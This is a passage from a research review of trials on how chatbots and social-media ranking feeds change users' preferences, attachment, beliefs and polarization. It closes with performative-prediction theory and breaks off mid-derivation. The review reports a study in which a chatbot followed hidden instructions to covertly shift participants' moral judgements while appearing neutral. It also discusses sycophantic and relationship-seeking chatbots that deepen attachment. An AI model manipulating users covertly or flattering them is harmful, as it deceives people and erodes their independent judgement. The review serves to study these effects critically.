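But Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They excluded 644 for missing too many daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and several hundred more for reasons such as too little use of the chatbot. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. One possible reason is that people who disliked discussing private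 matters with a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting preference and still found a clear effect of topic, but that adjustment can't correct for other differences between the people who stayed and those who left.

The researchers also looked for behaviour in the conversations that predicted a preference for AI at the end. Among the chatbot's behaviours, the strongest predictor was validating the user's feelings. An increase of one standard deviation in how often it did so was associated with 1.98 times the odds of choosing AI. Training on approval would plausibly encourage this behaviour. But the researchers didn't assign validation at random, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

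Shi and colleagues also ran two short lab experiments. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one in future.

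By the study's own counts, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (67.7%) had already chosen the AI before the conversation, as had 258 of the 415 in the human group (62.2%). The AI group therefore moved towards AI by only 2.4 percentage points, while the human group moved away from it by 16.7. The two questions had slightly different wording, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to do so again. They had found strangers much less judgemental than they expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. People who talked to the AI also raised their opinion of it, by 1.07 points for emotional support, but most of them had wanted an AI anyway.

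In these experiments, people rated the AI's conversation above the stranger's only if they had chosen the AI beforehand, even though a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic either way. Everyone who rates a companion app has chosen to use it, so a preference model trained on their ratings learns from the people most inclined to like the app.

### Loneliness and time spent with others

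People's preferences changed during this trial, but the questionnaires showed no effect of conversation type on the rest of their lives. Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes in the same 981 people: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that, with daily usage held constant, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with a text chatbot, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those in open-ended conversations. The later abstract on MIT Media Lab's site instead reports no significant effects of any assigned condition.

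Holding daily usage constant was questionable because usage depended on the condition. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the neutral voice 5.56 and users of the expressive voice 6.16. The adjusted comparison therefore leaves out any harm the expressive voice did by getting people to talk longer.

The remaining finding is a correlation between heavier use and worse outcomes. Regardless of their condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more were worse off at the end. In the March version they were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. That adjustment accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for events during the study. For example, someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and end the month lonelier.

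On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the study had no group without a chatbot.

### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

If people's reactions to a chatbot change as they get used to it, ratings from a first conversation are a poor guide to later ones. Kirk and colleagues could test this because they repeatedly measured 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person talked to one of five versions of a Llama model, which ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking meant that the model expressed emotion, joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people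 to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

In the first conversation, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They rated both as equally helpful throughout.

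Kirk and colleagues connect the fading appeal of warmth to training, because developers usually collect ratings of single conversations and warmth appeals most at first. A developer who measured engagement only on the first day would overestimate the warm version's later advantage nearly threefold. The developer would still pick the version that people found more engaging at the end of the month, but would overvalue its warmth, which would matter most where warmth has drawbacks.

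The downside in this trial was that people became more attached to relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. They reported more sadness when conversations ended (6.04 points on average) and relied on the chatbot a little more (2.71 points). At the end of the month, they also had a stronger desire for future AI companionship, by 5.83 points after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group that had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to this desire a month later. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as wanting something more while liking it less, which researchers also see in some addictions.

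The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Their answers about how sad they were to stop talking may therefore have reflected losing access to it, not just ending a conversation. The growing gap between the warm and cold versions was also modest and barely statistically significant.

People could also become attached to the chatbot in ways that had little to do with how warm it was. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell, and 23% came to like the chatbot less but miss it more. They estimate one extra such person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, which was built to avoid a relationship. That estimate and their odds ratio of 1.28 imply rates of about 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones. Some of the people who fitted this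 pattern with a cold version may have just given uneven answers from week to week. The same calculation gives about 27% for people who used a warm version and talked about personal matters, and 18% for people who used a cold version and did not.

As in the ChatGPT trial, topic mattered a lot. Discussing personal matters raised people's wish for future AI companionship by 7.50 points compared with discussing politics, more than the chatbot's warmth did. If both results hold for ordinary users, a training objective could change people considerably by drawing them into more personal conversations, even if the chatbot's tone stayed the same.

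Kirk and colleagues found no benefit or harm to wellbeing from a chatbot's warmth. The difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. That margin rules out all but very small effects over a month, which makes this a much firmer null result than most in this field. Talking about personal matters left people slightly worse off emotionally than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Mood improved after conversations with the warm versions, but the improvement shrank over the weeks.

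Users' beliefs changed more than their wellbeing did. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot moved people 14.48 points towards seeing it as a friend rather than a tool, although most still saw it as a tool. They also made people 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, an effect that appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single conversation.

The two best-designed trials found opposite trends in how understood people felt by their chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and that the decline was faster with the warm versions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood over time, most of all by the sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim's participants picked from a list of advice topics and had longer conversations, while Kirk's had shorter ones and half of them discussed government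 policy. Sycophancy also differs from warmth, because agreeing with someone is different from befriending them. Either difference might explain the opposite trends, but nobody has tested them side by side.

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. Training on approval would therefore tend to find the level of warmth that people like best, which in this trial was also the level at which they became most attached. It would probably not produce an extremely clingy chatbot.

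### Changing moral judgements on purpose

One experiment reports a change that lasted two weeks after a single session, though it tested deliberate persuasion. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. The chatbot discussed the scene in four of these conversations and chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs, in the other four.

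In the discussions of the scenes, hidden instructions told the chatbot to change the participant's rating without revealing that it was trying to. It was to lower first ratings above 5 by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the person's motives, and increase those below 5 by dwelling on harm and responsibility. It was to appear neutral and empathetic throughout.

People's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was instructed to argue. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who answered the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

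The lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues found no such drift over a five-minute neutral chat. Over two weeks, though, ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly even for scenes the chatbot had never mentioned, so some of the difference the chatbot had made disappeared.

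The study's overall measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. For scenes the chatbot discussed, it counts any move towards the middle as a success, while for the others it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose two ratings of 8 and 2 drift to 7 and 3 without any persuasion. They score an average of 0.31 by the first rule and 0.19 by the second, so the same drift in both groups would look like persuasion in the discussed scenes. The immediate effect is credible, but a fair estimate of what remained after two weeks would probably be smaller than the reported one.

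The title's "moral values" is also too broad a term for judgments of eight scenes, which the researchers picked because people had rated them as moderately immoral and were only moderately sure of their ratings. Participants' views on how much punishment each person deserved changed little. They rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation, but the ratings are only indirect evidence.

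The experiment shows that people are susceptible to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Training for approval would mostly push people in another direction, because a sycophantic chatbot would support the participant's first rating, whereas this one always argued against it. With either chatbot, a person's judgement can shift within five minutes while the conversation still feels pleasant and neutral.

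### How large, how lasting and how visible in behaviour

Most of these effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, at around d = 0.2 or a few points out of 100. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is reasonable if the effects carry over to ordinary users, but participants in the trials were paid to talk on a schedule, often about set topics. People who seek out a chatbot for emotional support may be more susceptible than paid participants, or may already have changed in the ways the trials measure. A third of the British sample had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the year before the trial.

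Nobody knows how long the larger effects last. Ibrahim, Shi and Kirk all took their final measurements when the conversations ended. A shift in preference on day 28 may have faded by day 60, particularly for people who stopped using the chatbot. For people who continue, the effects may keep growing, but Ibrahim's advice gap appeared early, which suggests that it levels off quickly.

The evidence is thinnest on what people do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded whom people said they would talk to, not whom they turned to. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about time spent with others and found no difference. Kirk and colleagues measured behaviour by counting goodbyes, but on average people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Some people with the coldest version said goodbye and then felt worse for it. The clearest difference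 in logged behaviour is in minutes of use between text and the expressive voice, which covers only people's use of the chatbot and not the rest of their lives.

Longer-term observational results look worse but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* followed up with Character.AI users about a year later and found that those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using them. Sustained companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people statistically accounted for the link. The three-week trial found no such loss of contact. Both results could be right if chatbots take a long time to displace friends, or if people who were already losing touch with their friends were more likely to keep using the app.

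## What have experiments on recommendation feeds shown?

Experiments on feeds come closer to testing a training objective than the month-long chatbot trials did, because researchers have changed the ranking for people using their own accounts. Some did this with the platform's cooperation, and others did it independently by paying people to change a setting or having them install browser software.

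Some of these studies compare the platform's ranking with a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. A chronological feed doesn't optimise anything, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole ranking system and can't separate the effect of rewarding clicks from the effects of the company's other choices.

### What an engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied which tweets Twitter's ranking selected before the platform became X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

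The tweets picked by the ranking were more partisan than the newest ones and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

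The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by whether the person wanted more like them. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about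 the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

This is the most direct comparison of two objectives in the feed research, but nobody used the simulated feed. It had only twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform can choose from far more posts, which might include civil ones from opponents that readers would welcome.

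*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment, not conducted on a live platform, that tested personalised rankings that rewarded engagement. The combination of personalisation and rewarding engagement increased both audience polarization and people's consumption of ideologically extreme content.

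### Why more engagement can mean less value

When people spend time on things they say they don't want, their survey answers may be too high-minded, or they may be telling the truth. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to maximise the benefit to its users but can see only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

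An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Erin opens an app every evening to see news from her friends, which is worth 10 points to her. The app then plays videos one after another. Each gives her half a point of enjoyment but takes time she values at one point, so on reflection she would rather skip them all. But some are hard to resist once they start. If each video has a probability p of being hard to resist, she watches p/(1 − p) videos on average before she stops.

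| Chance that the next video is hard to resist | Videos watched | Value of the evening to Erin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.5 |
| 96% | 24 | −2 |

In the last row the app is no longer worth opening, and once Erin realises this she deletes it. The company would see her engagement climb steadily and then fall to zero. The same two things happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Some users have long sessions that do them very little good, and some platform changes raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

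Suppose instead that the company makes the videos better, so that each is worth 1.5 points to Erin. She now chooses to watch nine, and her evening is worth 14.5 points. The log records nine videos, as it does in the 90% row, where her evening was worth 5.5 points. In the full model, too, more engagement can make users better or worse off, depending on how the content changes.

Erin wants the same things throughout, so a researcher looking for a preference shift would find none, even in the rows where she is much worse off. The simulated recommenders in section 2, by contrast, gained clicks by changing users' opinions. A company that also counted whether Erin came back next month would notice the last row but miss the one above it, where she still returns every evening for half a point.

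The Twitter audit's findings on political tweets fit this account, but it fits tweets in general much less well, because people liked those slightly more in the ranked feed.

### Turning the ranking off

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics on experiments that changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. In one of these experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the default ranking to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

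These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political knowledge, disagreement over issues and affective polarization (hostility towards people in the opposing party) did not change significantly over the three-month study.

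Some of these changes in content could have offset each other, since less incivility might soften people's views of their opponents while more untrustworthy political content might harden them. A chronological feed changes so many things at once that it is a poor test of the effect of any one of them.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes a narrower change during the same election, in which researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Participants saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers had chosen eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. Like-minded sources supplied most of what Facebook users saw, so the cut changed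 a sizeable part of the feed, but only a small fraction of the material from those sources was political information or news.

### Turning the ranking on

By 2020, most participants in a trial that turned off ranking could have used a ranked feed for years, and any influence it had on them might remain after the ranking was gone. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment switched ranking on for some of them.

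The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those marked with an asterisk were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (up to 1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (up to 3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
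| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

An index of all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 standard deviations when the ranking was switched on. In the other group, where it was switched off, the index rose by 0.02 instead of falling by a similar amount. The margin of error was about 0.04 either way, so the lack of a matching fall isn't due to a small sample.

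Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the accounts people followed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27%. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and about 15% of the chronological one. People newly exposed to the ranked feed were more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7% against 8.0%). Turning the ranking off does not unfollow these accounts, and at the end of the experiment these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

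Part of the shift that the algorithm causes is stored in the user's own settings and remains after the algorithm is removed. The Meta trials switched the ranking off, so they may not have measured its full effect.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to a ranking. They were older and better educated, and they used X more. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups could still differ in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control. The data on followed accounts cover only the 2,387 people whose account lists the researchers could collect.

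The political shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the direction of the effect may depend on the platform, its owner's preferences and the period. The trial also can't show that the engagement objective caused the conservative tilt. The much higher number of likes fits a ranking that rewards engagement, but X's other choices could have favoured the same accounts.

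### Changing one ingredient

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed where hostile political posts ranked in participants' X feeds and left the rest of the ranking alone. They did this without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server as they opened it, and a language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

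The preprint, which *Science* published in November 2025, reports two experiments with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. Participants' feeds stayed unchanged for three days. Then one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for a week, and the other added more of them. Each had its own control group. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

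Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, those shown fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those shown more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States.

In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by about 4. Both rose by similar amounts among people shown more of them. In the survey taken after the trial, the change in warmth remained but the changes in emotion had disappeared. Nobody measured warmth again later.

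Either result could be due to chance, since each only just passed the usual test for significance (p = 0.035 and 0.036). But two separate experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and moved people in opposite directions, so chance is a less likely explanation. Surprisingly, a 23% increase in exposure had as large an effect as a 91% cut, but both estimates have margins of error of about 2 degrees, so the true effects may be quite different in size. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

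Use of the platform did not change significantly, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that hiding hostile posts would reduce engagement only slightly, if at all. The trial was too small to support this conclusion firmly. In the experiment that added hostile posts, the group shown them reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real doubling would matter a great deal to a company. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, while political posts as a whole drew more than other posts. Ranking posts by engagement would therefore probably promote hostile ones mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

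*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tests alternative rankings on a larger sample. Its researchers recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024 and compared the platforms' default ranking with five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarization. They chose ten main outcomes in advance, including polarization, support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, mental health and engagement. According to the paper's subtitle, polarization fell "without Sacrificing Engagement". The study compares several ranking rules on the same outcomes over repeated surveys, which is close to the design that chatbot research lacks.

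Very small changes to a ranking can also affect how much people use a platform. In a field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a campaign on a video platform altered at most one in 400 of the recommendations people received. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The paper concludes that a one-time change in content can't explain these results by itself. This doesn't show that people's tastes changed, since a feed may also respond to a user's first reaction by showing more similar content.

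### How much a null result rules out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranked feed cools its users' feelings towards the opposing party by 0.1 degrees every three months. The X trial by Piccardi and colleagues had a margin of about 2 degrees, which is too wide to detect this change. If the effect accumulates, users are 4 degrees colder after ten years, which by the researchers' comparison is more than five years of the national trend. If each change wears off before the next arrives, they are only 0.1 degrees colder after ten years. A three-month trial would give the same null result in both cases.

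Trials that assign individual users to different feeds also can't measure effects that spread across the whole platform. A person assigned to a chronological feed still reads posts by friends and politicians who use the ranked one. If those people write angrier posts because anger gets more attention in the ranked feed, both groups in the trial see those posts. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook and Instagram study, and add that rankings influence whom people follow, which changes even a chronological feed over time. The ranking could have made the whole platform angrier without causing any difference between the groups.

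An average can also hide effects on some users. On X, the shift in policy views came mostly from users already inclined to agree with what the ranking promoted. If another ranking moved some users left and others right, the average might show no change.

These arguments explain how a large effect could escape detection, but they are not evidence that one exists. The null results still count against the claim that a ranking algorithm quickly makes each of its users hate the other party. If it did, some change should have appeared within three months of removing the ranking, or within seven weeks of adding it. On X, neither turning the ranking on nor turning it off changed affective polarization. Cutting like-minded content by a third did not change it either, among 23,377 people on Facebook. Anyone who still believes in a large effect has to argue that it builds slowly, can't be undone, or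 works through the whole population. For views on policy and current events, the X trial supports the idea that the effect can't be undone, but it does not support this for hostility between parties.

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings towards the other party within a week by removing nearly all of one kind of hostile post. X's ranking changes a feed in many ways at once. It increased the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%, for example, and those posts may dilute any hostility it also promotes. So hostile content can influence people even if the ordinary ranking as a whole doesn't make them measurably more hostile.

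### What carries over to chatbots

With both recommendation feeds and chatbots, people's opinions about particular matters changed more easily than their long-held attitudes. Turning on X's ranking algorithm changed views on the war in Ukraine but not party loyalty. After one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people were more certain that they had been right in a quarrel, but three weeks of using one did not change how much time people spent with others.

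The simulated Twitter feed also shows a risk for developers who want to replace clicks with people's stated wishes. Ranking the feed by readers' answers removed the hostility aimed at their own side but left the rest. Similarly, more than half of Ibrahim's participants chose to keep talking to the chatbot that took their side. Asking people what they want can correct an objective that rewards impulse, as in Erin's case, but it also rewards agreement.

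A feed can show only what somebody has posted. To increase exposure to hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to add some from other participants' feeds. A chatbot writes its own replies, and Li and colleagues argue that this may tie its behaviour more closely to the user's reactions. It can answer an objection the user has just raised and draw on fears or relationships the user has described. If it has a memory, it can bring these up weeks later, and it may be advising the same person on work, health and marriage. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has compared the size of the effects of feeds and chatbots.

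Chatbot users also often ask for advice, whereas feed users mostly scroll past posts they didn't ask for. Participants in the X trial saw an average of 158 posts a day, and changing some of those posts for a week moved their feelings about a political party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation produced a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale, or 17% of its range. The comparison is rough because people may change their minds more easily about a recent quarrel than about a political party, and because the chatbot experiment compared an agreeable system with a critical one. But there is little reason to assume that chatbots' effects will be as small as those of feeds.

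Other findings about feeds have no obvious counterpart in chatbots. A chatbot has no list of followed accounts to carry its influence into another setting, and no creators who learn to write what it promotes. The closest equivalent to the follow list is stored memory, which can preserve an earlier impression of the user. X's ranking also scores what its users do, while the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training are often not its users, so training may push a chatbot less toward pleasing a particular person.

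Switching X's ranking on had a different effect from switching it off, which matters for the design of chatbot trials. Someone who has consulted a chatbot for two years may have already changed how they make decisions or whom they confide in. Taking the chatbot away for a month could then show no effect, even if starting to use it had a large one. To measure the effect of starting, researchers would have to recruit people who rarely use chatbots and assign some of them to start, which becomes harder as fewer such people remain.

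## Does retraining on users' new behaviour undo the influence or entrench it?

When a feed or chatbot changes what people do, the company records the new behaviour and the next version learns from it. On X, for example, people who started using the ranked feed began to follow more conservative accounts. A ranking retrained on their follows and clicks would treat those follows as evidence of their taste. Retraining could correct an earlier system's mistakes, since it adds new evidence about what people want, but it could also build the earlier system's influence into the next one.

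### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out the standard theory of this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A feed that predicts a click puts the post near the top, where more people click on it.

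Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. Training looks for the model with the lowest loss on that data, where loss is a number for how wrong the predictions are. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a rule D(θ), which gives the data that people produce when the company uses a model with settings θ. A stable point is a model that fits the data it produces better than any other model would, so retraining leaves it unchanged:

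$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Loss}\big(\theta,\ D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big)$$

The best achievable model, which they call the performative optimum, has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it:

$$\theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Loss}\big(\theta,\ D(\theta)\big)$$

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a video feed with invented numbers. Without the feed's influence, Farid clicks on 70% of football videos and 30% of cookery videos. For every percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, his click rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point.

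The company trains its first model on Farid's behaviour before any model has influenced it, so the model predicts a 70% click rate for football. While that model is running, his actual click rate is 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, his rate rises to 74.8%, and after a few more rounds both settle at 75%. The model is then stable, and its predictions match his behaviour exactly.

It doesn't have the lowest loss, though. Its average squared error is 0.1875, while a model that predicts 83.3% for football and 16.7% for cookery has an error of 0.1833, even though Farid then clicks on only 76.7% of football videos. The second model's predictions are off by nearly seven points, but they make his habits more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. So "best achievable" means the lowest loss, which the model reaches partly by changing Farid. Similarly, the news recommender in section 2 could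 become more accurate by making its audience more predictable.

The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the two ways of lowering the loss learning and steering. Learning means fitting people as they are under the current model. Steering means moving them to where they are easier to fit. Retraining involves only learning, because each round fits data that people have already produced and doesn't account for how they will react next. Farid still ends up five points more devoted to football than he would otherwise have been, an induced shift that occurs as a side effect.

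A company can easily check whether its model is stable by collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether anything changes. It can't check in the same way whether its model is the best achievable, because current data don't show how people would react to a model that nobody has released. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data from a stable point never contradict the model. Farid's company would see accurate predictions and no sign of the five points.

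### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single one if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, so when γ is large, a change in the data moves the best settings less. Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training moves the settings. People's reaction to a new model therefore has to be weak relative to how steeply the loss rises. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For Farid, the distance falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

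A stronger reaction can keep retraining from ever settling on one model. One of the paper's examples behaves like a traffic app. When the app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The company retrains on the clear road, the app predicts no jam, and the drivers all come back. The two predictions alternate for ever, and no stable model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if even one of their assumptions doesn't hold. The loss of a large neural network, such as the model behind a chatbot, is not strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what makes the retraining loop unstable than as a guarantee for real products.

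Under similar assumptions, a stable model also can't be far from the best achievable one, and the maximum distance between them shrinks as ε does. This may reassure a company that wants a low loss, but it doesn't measure how much the system has changed its users.

The theory so far assumes that people have no memory. D(θ) depends only on the current model, so a person who has used a feed for ten years reacts to a new version exactly as a newcomer would. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next batch of data depend on people's previous state as well as on the new model. The condition for settling then becomes stricter:

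$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

If β and γ are equal, people's reaction now has to stay below 1/2 for retraining to settle, rather than below 1 as before. In an example from Brown and colleagues, each new outcome equals 1, plus ε times the last outcome (the memory term), plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction to the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the one before. With ε = 0.4, the outcome settles at 5, compared with about 1.7 if the memory term is removed. With ε = 0.6, it grows without limit, but would settle at 2.5 if the memory term were removed. Habits that persist after a model is replaced can therefore multiply its influence.

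A company might try to avoid this by waiting for people to settle before it retrains. Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applicants, in three groups that learned about each new model at different times. Waiting for all three groups to catch up could save some rounds of retraining but took longer overall. For this kind of population, retraining with or without the wait leads to the same stable point, so waiting leaves the model's influence unchanged. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that real people respond by a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive they are.

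### How much of a settled prediction is the system's own influence?

These conditions mostly concern weak influence, but on a large platform, a video's position may matter much more than its quality. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does when influence is strong.

His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time has two parts. One depends on a stable signal s, such as the quality of the video, which the model can't affect. The other depends on the model's current prediction m, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently:

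$$\text{average watch time} = a\,s + b\,m$$

The number a is the strength of the signal, and b is the strength of the model's influence. If the company trains for squared error on this data, the best new prediction is simply the average watch time. Developers often add a penalty d that discourages large predictions, and this divides the result by 1 + d:

$$m_{\text{next}} = \frac{a\,s + b\,m}{1+d}$$

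If b is positive, repeated retraining settles when b is smaller than 1 + d. The prediction it settles on is

$$m = \frac{a}{1+d-b}\,s$$

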